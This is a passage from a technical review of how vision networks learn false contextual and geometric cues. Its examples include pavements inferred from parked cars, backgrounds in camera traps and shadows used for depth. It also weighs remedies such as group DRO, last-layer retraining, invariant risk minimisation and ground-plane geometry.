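where α is a fixed threshold. Erasing cars affected the road in 21 percent of cases and the pavement, which ADE20K calls "sidewalk", in 22 percent. The measure counts changes in either direction, so not every one of these was a new error. But in one example the network marked a pavement where there was none as soon as the car had gone. Other dependencies looked harmless. Erasing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in half the cases, often because the network relabelled the pot as a rubbish bin, which is what an empty pot looks like.

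### Training on the edited photographs

Shetty and colleagues also tried to remove the false rules by adding photographs with erased objects to the training data. The pixels outside the erased area keep their labels, so the network is trained to label pavement correctly even when a car has been erased from the scene. This is a simple way to give the network knowledge through its training data.

The choice of objects to erase mattered a lot. Erasing them at random lowered the mIoU on ADE20K from 0.377 to 0.320. The researchers attributed this to large objects, such as beds and mountains, which are hard to remove cleanly. The best version reached 0.385 by mostly erasing classes that the network already segmented well and penalising the network for still finding the erased object. Erasing cars now affected the segmentation of the road in 9 percent of cases and of the pavement in 14 percent.

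The researchers then compared the two networks on unedited photographs, 258 with cars and 149 without:

| Training | Road IoU, with cars | Road IoU, without cars | Pavement IoU, with cars | Pavement IoU, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| With objects erased | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The gap in pavement results between streets with and without cars shrank from 0.27 to 0.19. Three quarters of the reduction came from better results on streets without cars, and the rest from slightly worse results on streets with them. So the network probably came to rely less on cars, although most of the gap remained.

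For the classifier, the team also tried a loss that directly penalises a wrong order of scores. It cut the failure rate from 95 to 36 percent for mice, and from 34 to 25 percent for all classes. But the method that did best on the edited images didn't always do best on real ones. On UnRel, a set of photographs of objects in unusual situations, the classifier trained with this loss had a mean average precision of 0.52, compared with 0.50 for conventional training. Adding photographs with random objects erased gave 0.54, even though it only cut the failure rate for all classes to 32 percent. The order was reversed when every training photograph showed at least two kinds of object.

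### Inpainting traces and empty streets

Inpainting can leave traces, and a network might react to those instead of to the missing object. Shetty and colleagues reply that traces should have disturbed all classes, whereas most erasures had little effect on most classes. This is a good argument against a general sensitivity to traces, but it is weaker for cars, because erasing a car leaves traces on the road where it stood.

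Later researchers have taken more care over this. *What Do They See?* (2026), on models that drive from camera images, uses photorealistic inpainting instead of black or blurred patches because it keeps the edited images closer to the model's training images. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) checked this directly by remaking 1,306 edited scenes with a very different inpainting model, and its main findings about which objects matter to image-describing models held up.

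Traces of inpainting also make the results of the remedy harder to interpret. A network trained on inpainted images may have adapted to inpainting, which would lower the affected shares even if the network still relied on cars. The unedited photographs are better evidence, but a street without cars may be a country lane with a narrow, overgrown pavement that is hard to segment for other reasons, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap of 0.27 to the missing cars. The rise from 0.40 to 0.46 avoids both problems because both networks were tested on the same unedited photographs.

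### Context in Cityscapes

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, built a saliency map out of interventions. Their method keeps the object, paints everything around it in a uniform colour, and then looks for the smallest part of the surroundings that it has to restore to get the original prediction back. It does this by minimising

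λ × (area restored) + (average loss of class score inside the object)

where λ sets how strongly the method prefers small areas. If the object alone is enough, the map stays empty.

The first test used images of handwritten digits in which one digit always came with a certain background texture, in either the top or the bottom half. More than 90 percent of the map's weight fell in the correct half. Gradient-based maps did about as well as guessing, at around 50 percent.

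On Cityscapes, when the network correctly labelled a cyclist or motorcyclist (the "rider" class), bicycles made up the largest share of the surroundings that mattered, with 22 percent of the map's total weight. Their share was 10 percent when the network mistook a rider for a pedestrian. It was 18 percent when the network mistook a pedestrian for a rider, compared with 3 percent for correctly labelled pedestrians. In one image, the network labelled the head, shoulders and arms of someone pushing a pram as a rider, and the map highlighted the arms and the pram's handles.

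These numbers show where the network gets its evidence, but the rule isn't obviously bad, because a bicycle under a person is a large part of what makes that person a rider. A clearer case comes from COCO, where a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse. When the researchers removed the surroundings, it labelled the same pixels as a cow. That is only one picture, though, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

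### Animals at new camera sites

Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, are a natural experiment because each camera keeps the same background for months. For *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on images from ten sites in the American Southwest. It got 19 percent of new images from those sites wrong, and 41 percent of images from nine other sites in the region. Adding more images from the same sites hardly helped. In a version that used only rectangular crops of the animals, using all the training images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new sites from 80.6 to 83.4 percent.

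This result is often attributed to backgrounds, and they do seem to contribute. Cropping the images to the animals removed most of the background, and the gap in error between old and new sites fell from 22 to 11 percentage points. But the error at new sites was still more than double that at old ones (19.6 against 8.1 percent). Lighting and the camera's angle and distance also change at a new site, and the researchers didn't vary any of these separately. Cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input, so the background may not account for all of the reduction.

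Newer systems do much better at unfamiliar sites. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites an earlier classifier whose accuracy fell from 95.6 percent at its training sites to 68.7 percent elsewhere. Fergus's own classifier, adapted from a French one to British wildlife, reached 90.6 percent on photographs from a separate citizen-science project. Like most current systems, it works in two stages: a detector finds the animal, and a classifier receives only the cropped image, which leaves out most of the background. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that today's classifiers would ignore the background if given the full image. Some loss of accuracy at new sites is still normal, according to *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026).

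### Detectors and segmentation networks in 2026

Current object detectors still depend on context. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) replaced the backgrounds of single-object COCO photographs with other natural scenes. They tested five detectors, from the older Faster R-CNN to the recent YOLO26M and RF-DETR. The number of missed objects rose by 90 to 227 percent, including 159 percent for YOLO26M and 184 percent for RF-DETR, so the newer designs have not solved the problem. False alarms fell. When the detectors missed an object, they usually proposed no box for it at all, and only rarely proposed one with too little confidence.

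Pasting could have caused some of this, but the size of the drop depended on the scene. The researchers ranked the new backgrounds by how often the object and that kind of scene occur together, relative to chance. For the least compatible fifth, the share of objects with at least one roughly correct box fell by 22.5 percent. For the middle fifth it fell by only 3.6 percent, although the pasting procedure was the same. Oddly, it fell by 9.9 percent for the most compatible fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that an object pasted into a familiar scene doesn't match the finer patterns of lighting and scale expected there.

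The same pattern appeared more weakly in unedited COCO photographs. Compared with the middle group, the detectors missed 29 to 66 percent more objects in the least compatible scenes and 8 to 23 percent more in the most compatible ones. Objects in these groups may also differ in size or visibility, so I put more weight on the two results together than on either alone.

After retraining with about 11,000 manipulated images, YOLO missed 9 to 21 percent fewer objects in unedited photographs, depending on the manipulation. It also output 22 to 36 percent more boxes, which alone would reduce misses, so it isn't clear how much of this modest gain comes from weaker reliance on context.

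Models that combine images with language make similar mistakes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP, which matches images with text, tends to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train" when it sees railway tracks, whatever object is on them. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5, since superseded, overlooked a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. Four models scored between 96 and 100 on 50 easy questions about which objects were present. Their scores dropped to around 60 when the researchers asked about less expected objects in the same images, or about plausible ones that were absent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the object changed along with its fit to the scene, and a distant vehicle may be harder to see than a baseball bat.

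Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, trained segmentation networks to outline land birds and waterbirds. The background matched the bird in half the images of one training set and in 95 percent of another set of the same size. The test images were the same for both and contained every combination of bird and background equally often. Training on the 95 percent set raised the share of bird pixels that a network built on ResNet-50 labeled as the wrong bird from 5.7 to 12.6 percent. The share it mistook for background rose only from 2.6 to 4.0 percent, so the network still found the birds but used the background to decide which type they were.

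The effect was smaller in real photographs of cats and dogs, where the animal correlated with an indoor or outdoor setting. Wrong labels rose from 8.4 to 11.6 percent with ResNet-50, and from 2.5 to 3.3 percent with a newer transformer. For the birds, the standard remedies of giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss or mixing other backgrounds into the training images only lowered the ResNet-50 figure from 12.6 to 11.7 percent.

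Achara and colleagues also replaced the background of the test images with a flat colour. Networks trained on the correlated set still confused the two kinds of bird more often than those trained on the balanced set. The networks from the correlated set had apparently learned less about the birds themselves, as gradient starvation would predict. Hiding the context from such a network when it makes predictions would therefore not fully fix the problem.

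## How far can data and scale go without explicit knowledge?

The strongest argument against writing knowledge into networks is historical. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in these fields first built their own understanding into their systems, which helped for a while but then held them back, until systems based on search or learning overtook theirs. In vision, deep networks with little built-in structure beyond convolution and a few invariances replaced hand-designed detectors.

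Applied to false rules, the lesson would be to collect more images, train larger models or improve the training objective rather than writing down how streets look. This is partly right, because images from more towns will include more pavements without parked cars, and training on them makes the network more likely to learn what a kerb looks like.

More data increases the number of the rare cases that matter most for safety, but not their share. If one street scene in a million shows a person lying in the road, ten million images contain about ten such scenes and a billion contain about a thousand. A thousand may well be enough to learn from, which weakens the usual objection that these cases stay rare at any scale. But ordinary training minimises average loss, so scenes that make up a millionth of the data have little effect on the result. In the theorem by LaBonte and Muthukumar, the shortcut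 also wins because counterexamples make up a vanishing share of the data.

A chess program that plays against itself can generate as many counterexamples to a false rule as it needs, because the rules of chess determine who won. A perception network for street scenes, however, has only the recordings and labels that people give it.

### Two cues that the data cannot separate

Suppose every pavement in the training data has both a kerb and a parked car beside it, and nothing else has either. The rules "kerb means pavement" and "car means pavement" then give the same answer on every training image, so they have the same loss, whichever loss the developers choose. Training may still lead to one rule rather than the other, for example because of simplicity bias. But the images and labels would be the same whichever rule the developers wanted, so training would lead to the same rule in either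 case, and adding more images of the same kind would not change this.

The problem can remain even when the cues sometimes disagree. Suppose half the data come from each of two towns, and the two cues' errors are independent. The invented numbers below are the share of strips on which each cue is right, under two assumptions about the world.

| Assumption | Kerb, town A | Kerb, town B | Car, town A | Car, town B |
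|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kerb is the stable cue | 90% | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| The car is the stable cue | 95% | 85% | 90% | 90% |

When the data from the two towns are mixed, both assumptions produce the same data. Both cues are right on 81 percent of the strips, only the kerb on 9 percent, only the car on 9 percent, and neither on 1 percent. No procedure can identify the stable cue from the mixture alone. If each image is labelled with its town, counting how often each cue is right in each town is enough to identify it.

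*ZIN* (Lin et al., 2022) proved the general version of this. If the data is not divided into environments, meaning parts collected under different conditions, it is impossible to learn which features are stable without some further assumption or information.

The division also has to be suitable. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out that two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't show which correlations are stable. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relationship. They also criticise shuffling data before training. The original NIST handwritten digits were collected from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST mixed the writers, which removed the evidence of what stays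 the same across them.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gets the missing information from labels that mark the spurious cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to test it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The images fall into four groups by type of bird and background. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

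Instead of the average loss over all these images, group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and n_g for the number of images in group g. The algorithm keeps an importance q_g for each group, and these add up to 1. For each training image, it does the following:

1. It multiplies the importance of the image's group by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that image and η is a step size.
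2. It rescales all the importances so that they add up to 1 again.
3. It adjusts the network to lower the loss on the image, by an amount proportional to q_g.

A group with high losses therefore gains influence until the network handles it better.

Group DRO did not work reliably at first. A large network can memorise all its training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and once the training loss is near zero for every group, no group has a much higher loss for the method to prioritise. On the CelebA dataset of celebrity photographs, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1 percent accuracy on the worst group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 76.9 percent with group DRO and 60.0 percent with ordinary training.

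A much stronger penalty on large weights prevents the memorising. With that penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 84.6 percent for group DRO but fell to 21.3 percent for ordinary training. Ordinary training minimises only the average loss, so a network that can no longer memorise the exceptions misclassifies them. Sagawa and colleagues then added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the group's size, because small groups are easier to overfit. This term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5 percent.

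After a wider search for good settings, group DRO reached 91.4 percent and ordinary training 63.7 percent. Sampling equally often from each group gave 88.0 percent, so most of the gain came from knowing the groups and fairly little from group DRO's objective.

### Training twice

Labelling the background of every training image is expensive. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) try to use a network's mistakes to find the minority group. They train a first network for a limited time, collect the training images it gets wrong, and train a second network on data in which those images appear several times. This relies on the first network learning the false rule before it memorises the exceptions. On Waterbirds, the method worked when the first network was trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worst-group accuracy dropped with too few or too many.

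The first network misclassified 87.5 percent of the waterbirds on land. These made up 19.1 percent of its mistakes, compared with 1.2 percent of the training data. However, the figures imply that about half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network missed these because waterbirds make up only 23 percent of the data. Leaving them out of the repeated examples lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7 to 80.7 percent, so part of the method's success probably comes from correcting the imbalance between the two kinds of bird.

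The method still needs group labels for the validation images, which developers use to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 62.5 percent, below the 72.6 percent that ordinary training reached with well-chosen settings. The method doesn't need many labels, though. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.9 percent with 119 labelled validation images and 76.0 percent with about half as many.

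### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network in the ordinary way, then discard its last layer and keep everything before it fixed. They draw a balanced set from the validation images, with as many images from each group as the smallest group contains, and train a new last layer on it. They repeat this with ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

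Published worst-group results for ordinary training on Waterbirds vary a lot, because they depend on the settings.

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None, or validation images for tuning | 60.0–74.9% | 97.0–98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Equal sampling of groups | Training and validation images | 88.0% | 95.1% |
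| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation images | 92.9% | 94.2% |

All the remedies lower average accuracy by a few points. This is expected because the average here weights each group by its share of the training data, where the background is a useful cue.

Last-layer retraining can only work if the earlier layers already extract the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on data in which the background always matched the bird correctly classified only 38.4 percent of the worst group on ordinary test images. On grey backgrounds it got 94 percent right, nearly matching a network trained only on images of birds against grey. It could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

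This is the best evidence for scale among these results. The network had already learned features from ImageNet that also distinguished the birds. Large and varied pretraining can therefore supply the core feature even when the final dataset does not require it. But pretraining did not make the network rely on the right features. To do that, Kirichenko and colleagues used a small set of images chosen so that the background did not predict the type of bird.

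They also trained a network from scratch on stacked images like those Shah and colleagues had used, with a handwritten digit above a more complex object. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 percent of the training images, a new classifier could recover the object from the network's features almost as well as if the digit had never been there. When the digit always matched the label, this still worked for simpler objects, such as coats and dresses, but much less well for cars and trucks. So whether a network retains the core feature, here the object, seems to depend on how many counterexamples the training data contains and how much harder the object is to learn than the digit.

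Retraining only the last layer has limits elsewhere too. A standard ImageNet network classified 21.4 percent of images by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 percent, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4 percent. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They retrain a classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

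LaBonte and Muthukumar object that Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining both depend on assumptions that lack theoretical support. The first requires the network to learn the spurious feature faster than the core feature, and the second requires it to learn both features.

### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs less specific information. Developers only have to specify which environment each image came from, without naming or labelling the spurious cue. The method then searches for features whose relationship to the image's label is the same in every environment.

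Arjovsky and colleagues tested it on the coloured digits described earlier, treating the two parts of the training data as environments. The best log-odds weight for colour is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 in one environment and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 in the other. Shape matches three quarters of the labels in both, so its best weight is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in each. Only the rule based on shape can therefore make the best use of its cue in both environments with a single weight.

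The practical version of IRM turns this into a penalty. Let R_e be the average loss in environment e, and multiply the network's output f by a number w. Training minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero if making the network's answers slightly more or less confident would not lower the loss in that environment. A shape rule with weight 1.10 has a derivative of zero in both environments. A colour rule fitted to the mixture has a weight of 1.73. Its answers are too confident in one environment and not confident enough in the other, so its derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087.

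These penalties are small. The colour rule's total loss over the two environments is 0.85 and the shape rule's is 1.12, so the shape rule is preferred only if λ is above about 19. The result therefore depends heavily on the λ that developers choose.

With a suitable λ, IRM scored 66.9 percent in the test, compared with 17.1 percent for ordinary training. Its guarantee for linear models requires about 100 environments when there are 100 input dimensions and 10 independent features to keep. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove an equivalent guarantee for nonlinear networks, although two environments were enough in their digit experiment.

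### The DomainBed comparison

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether such methods help on data from an environment absent from training. Its test suite, DomainBed, contained nine training methods and seven datasets, including the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same network, augmentations and number of attempts at finding good settings, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

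In the study, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. With settings chosen using only the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent, IRM 66.0 and the best method 67.2. The study's version of ordinary training also beat the best earlier results found for four datasets. The suspected reasons were a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data.

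Results on the coloured digits depend heavily on the choice of settings. IRM scored 51.8 percent and ordinary training 52.0 when the researchers tuned both methods on the training environments. Tuning them on data from the test environment instead raised IRM to 70.2 percent and ordinary training to 58.5. These figures are averages over three choices of test environment, so they are not comparable with the 66.9 percent above. As in the earlier digit experiment, tuning on the training environments favours networks that use the colour.

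DomainBed is compatible with the Waterbirds results. Its methods had labels for each image's environment, such as photograph or sketch, but no labels identifying the spurious cue. In DomainBed, group DRO gave more weight to whole environments with high losses, which helps little if the same spurious correlation holds in every environment.

These comparisons date from 2019 to 2022, and the image experiments mostly used ResNet-50. More recent evidence is not much more encouraging, since such remedies barely helped in the 2026 segmentation tests by Achara and colleagues.

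### Labels and augmentations as knowledge

Each remedy that worked used information that the original images and labels did not contain. Sagawa and colleagues define the groups from prior knowledge of the spurious correlation, so a developer who has never thought of parked cars won't label them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method also requires someone to know about the correlation and define groups accordingly, which may be difficult in practice.

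Augmentation, which alters training images at random, also draws on prior knowledge. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as removing features, since a network learns to ignore whatever the alterations keep changing. If the alterations happen to cancel the spurious correlation, accuracy in new environments should improve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left augmentation out of their digit experiments, and noted that rotating the digits in a dataset designed to test rotation would use too much prior knowledge.

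Converting the coloured digits to grey shows how powerful such knowledge can be. It beat IRM by six points in the test because a single line of code removed colour, which was known to be irrelevant to the task. The same line would remove information that a network needs to read traffic lights. Erasing cars from photographs, as Shetty and colleagues did, likewise relies on the judgement that a pavement is still a pavement without cars.

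This knowledge is much less detailed than a description of a street. It only identifies the cue to distrust, and the network still has to learn what a pavement looks like. That fits fairly well with Sutton's view, since the networks that succeeded in computer vision also had a few invariances built in. If developers can name the false cue and collect a hundred or so images in which the correlation doesn't hold, they may not need to write down anything about scene geometry or behaviour.

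### Traces of the camera in pretrained encoders

Some false cues are hard to name because people can't see them. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether one can tell from the outputs of 47 vision encoders how a photograph was taken or processed. Vision encoders are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use. Some of the 47 had learned from class labels, some from images alone, and some, like CLIP, from images with captions.

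The researchers covered 95 percent of each photograph to hide its content, and trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from the encoders' output. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11 percent of the time. The classifier's accuracy exceeded 20 percent with every caption-trained encoder and 30 percent with some.

To test whether this interferes with recognition, they photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. An encoder then had to match each photograph with its partner from the other kind of camera. Some encoders almost always succeeded when all the candidates came from the other kind of camera. When the wrong candidates came from the same kind of camera as the query, success could fall below 85 percent, because the encoder sometimes ranked one of them above the correct match.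 Caption-trained encoders showed the largest drops.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, suspected that the cause was a link in the training data between content and camera settings. In about 40 million captioned web images that still carried camera information, pictures of football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A network can use traces of these settings as a shortcut to the caption.

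They tested this by creating correlations of known strength. They recompressed every image in ImageNet with one of 22 JPEG settings, and varied the probability that an image got the setting assigned to its class. The stronger the correlation, the more the trained networks' predictions depended on compression. The networks also encoded more information about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. Strong correlations lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images with the same artificial correlation.

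They repeated the test with camera settings, using three sets of 6.4 million captioned images each. The sets differed in how strongly topic and camera settings were related. Camera settings interfered most with the networks trained on the set where this relationship was strongest, and these networks were also the worst at recognising content.

More data does not necessarily weaken such links. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet, were more sensitive to these traces than those trained on the standard version. The link between compression and class is also slightly stronger in the larger collection, at 0.067 compared with 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training recipes differed slightly, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. A network trained on synthetic images from Stable Diffusion, all compressed identically, was still sensitive to compression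 and resizing.

Two remedies helped. The first was to blur training images, vary their colours and convert some to greyscale. The second was to add a small corrective layer to a finished network, trained so that a classifier could no longer predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. "Distraction" is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between tests where the trace points towards the right answer and tests where it points away.

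| Remedy | Accuracy | Distraction by compression | Distraction by resizing | Distraction by camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Blur, colour changes and grey | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Corrective layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The effects are small in this network even without a remedy, so camera traces are probably a minor problem for most ordinary photographs. They could matter more to a carmaker that trains on images from one camera and later installs a different one. Training on the altered images also raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture, from 26.4 to 30.0 percent on sketches and from 34.5 to 37.7 percent on artworks and other renditions.

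The corrective layer had learned only to hide compression, but it also reduced distraction by resizing and camera type. Developers may therefore not have to list every false cue, as long as the one they name is similar enough to the others. This probably would not extend to parked cars, because a car beside a pavement and a monitor behind a keyboard have less in common than low-level traces do.

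## Does knowledge of scene geometry correct false distance cues?

Knowledge of scene geometry has corrected false distance cues only in part, although it looks ideal for use as explicit knowledge because the laws of projection are the same everywhere and people can write them down exactly. It helped most when developers gave a network a measurement, such as the camera's height, and forced the network to use it for every prediction. When geometry entered only through the training loss, it did not stop the network from learning a false rule.

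### Two ways to judge distance from one image

A toy car nearby and a real car far away can cover the same pixels, so judging distance from a single image always takes some assumption about the scene. In a simple pinhole camera, similar triangles relate the scene to the image. An object of height H at distance Z covers h pixels, where h/f = H/Z and f is the focal length in pixels. Therefore

Z = fH / h

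The point where an object touches the ground gives another estimate. If the camera is at height Y above flat ground, that point appears y pixels below the horizon, where y/f = Y/Z, and so

Z = fY / y

The size formula only works if the network recognises the object and has the right size for it. A van 2 m tall at 16.5 m appears as tall in the image as a car 1.5 m tall at 12.4 m. The ground formula also works for objects the network does not recognise, but it assumes that the ground is flat, that the object stands on it, and that the network has the right camera height and horizon.

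For example, take a focal length of 720 pixels, a camera height of 1.65 m and a contact point 72 pixels below the horizon. The distance is 720 × 1.65 / 72 = 16.5 m. If the driver brakes and the camera tips down by 2 degrees, the scene moves up in the image by about 720 × tan 2° = 25 pixels. A network that still uses the old horizon position measures 47 pixels instead of 72 and puts the object at 25 m. If the camera tips up by the same angle, the network gets 12 m. The error grows quickly with distance. For an object at 40 m, the same downward tilt gives about 260 m.

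### What MonoDepth learned

*How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) tested which distance cue four networks use by cutting cars out of road images and pasting them back in at other plausible places. The images came from KITTI, a driving dataset recorded with cameras fixed to a car. One of the networks, MonoDepth, had learned from stereo pairs, images taken at the same moment by two cameras side by side.

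The pasted cars represented distances from one to three times the original. When a car both shrank and moved up towards the horizon, as it would in reality, three of the four networks estimated its distance well and the fourth overestimated it. When only the position changed, all four still got the distance roughly right. When only the size changed, none of their distance estimates changed, even for a car at a third of its original size.

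So the networks behaved as if they used the ground formula and ignored the size formula. The ground formula is valid in itself, and it also works for objects not seen in training. But its accuracy depends on whether the network detects when the camera moves.

MonoDepth corrected only partly for changes in camera pitch. In unedited KITTI images, the horizon shifts by up to about 10 pixels as the car pitches. For each pixel of true shift, the horizon implied by MonoDepth's depth maps moved by only 0.60 pixels, where 1 would be a full correction and 0 none. Van Dijk and de Croon also cropped images at different heights to imitate a pitch of 2 to 3 degrees, and reported a slope of 0.71 for that test in an earlier version of their paper. The other three networks also underestimated the change in pitch, and all four underestimated sideways tilt.

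The crops also changed the estimated distances of obstacles. If MonoDepth corrected an obstacle's position by the same 71 percent, about 7 of the 25 pixels in the example would remain uncorrected. It would then estimate 15 or 18 m for the object at 16.5 m, and 32 or 53 m for an object at 40 m.

MonoDepth also missed some obstacles. When the researchers pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the depth map showed flat road in their place. Yet MonoDepth detected black triangles that don't resemble anything found on a road. Detection seems to depend on the object's lower edge. MonoDepth still detected a car with its middle cut away, as long as the bottom and side edges remained. In a test with 60 backgrounds, a black bottom edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average distance error below 10 percent, while a white edge failed despite a similar contrast with the road.

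Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow underneath, so MonoDepth had probably learned to find obstacles by their shadows. With a black shadow painted under them, the dog and the fridge appeared in the depth map, although the fridge was visible only up to the gap between its doors. The test covered only a handful of pasted objects, but relying on shadows is the same kind of false rule as in the parked car example.

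### Why the stereo loss did not prevent this

MonoDepth's training loss already contained geometry. Two cameras a distance B apart see the same object at slightly different horizontal positions, and the difference, called the disparity, is

d = fB / Z

During training, the network predicts disparity from one image of a stereo pair. The training program uses that prediction to rebuild one image from the other, and the loss measures how much the result differs from the real image. With the cameras half a metre apart, an object at 16.5 m has a disparity of 22 pixels. If the network puts it at 12 m, the program shifts it by 30 pixels and the rebuilt image is visibly wrong.

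Like the ordinary loss on labels, however, this loss depends only on the distances the network predicts, not on the cues it uses. While the camera stays at one height and hardly tilts, the vertical position of the contact point gives nearly the right distance, so the loss is low. Relying on vertical position would raise the loss on images with a strong tilt, but KITTI has few of them. Networks trained on video use a similar multi-view loss that compares frames taken moments apart. The two such networks in the study also relied on vertical position.

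The second view is also unavailable after training. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2020) explain in *Monocular Depth Estimation Based On Deep Learning* that such networks need stereo pairs or video to learn but predict from single images. They therefore lack the evidence that could expose a wrong distance when they make predictions, which is when it would be most useful.

van Dijk and de Croon suggest two possible causes: too little variation in the training images, or the design of convolutional networks, which handle shifts in position better than changes in size. They leave open which is right. If it is the former, training on tilted and shifted images might be enough. Another option is to keep a second view at prediction time. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) found that visual illusions consistently misled the single-image models it tested, and proposes supplementing them with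 depth from matching two views.

### Horizons and ground planes

Combining the two distance formulas gives an equation without the distance:

H = hY / y

If a camera is 1.65 m above the ground, an object that is 65 pixels tall in the image and has its base 72 pixels below the horizon is about 1.5 m tall, which is plausible for a car. If the object were 200 pixels tall with its base in the same place, it would be 4.6 m tall, and a detector that called it a car would almost certainly be wrong.

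In *Putting Objects in Perspective* (2006), Derek Hoiem, Alexei Efros and Martial Hebert built this relation into a probabilistic model of outdoor photographs. The model assigns lower probability to objects of implausible size and uses confident detections to help locate the horizon. It applies this knowledge at inference and estimates the horizon anew for each image, which MonoDepth did not fully do. However, the test photographs varied in many ways at once, so they do not isolate the effect of a changed camera.

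Later systems use the ground plane differently. *DAPM* (2026), a depth network for drones, takes as input a map of the distance to the ground at each pixel, computed from the camera's height, tilt and field of view by assuming the ground is perfectly flat. The map is not a hard constraint, because hills and errors in the measured tilt would make it wrong.

Camera height can also be used in the training loss. The camera's height above the road can be calculated from a depth map, and *Cross-Vehicle 3D Geometric Consistency for Self-Supervised Surround Depth Estimation on Articulated Vehicles* (2026) penalises the difference between this height and the measured one. The measured height supplies the absolute scale, which video from one camera lacks. According to the paper, earlier methods that located the ground from the network's own depth estimates could be unstable early in training, when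 those estimates were still poor. If all the training images come from one camera height, this loss has the same limit as the stereo loss.

*ERA* (2026), a robot navigation system, applies the camera's known height at inference instead. It fits a ground plane to an unscaled depth map and rescales the whole map so that the camera sits at that height above the plane. On 316 rendered frames, the average distance error was 16.7 percent. With a perfect scale for each frame, it would have been 3.3 percent, so most of the error came from recovering the scale. When no ground is visible, the system has to use other frames or a rough guess at the height.

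### Depth built into the architecture

A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so if an object moves sideways in the image, its pattern of responses moves with it, a property called equivariance. Driving forward, however, makes objects appear larger. When the camera advances 4 m toward a car 20 m away, the car's image grows by a factor of 20/16 = 1.25. An ordinary convolutional layer has no built-in way to treat the larger image as the same pattern.

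*DEVIANT* (Kumar, Brazil and colleagues, 2022) replaces the filters in GUP Net, a conventional 3D object detector, with filters that work at three related scales and respond consistently to such changes of size. The argument is exact only for flat patches that face the camera, so the paper treats a car as a set of small patches.

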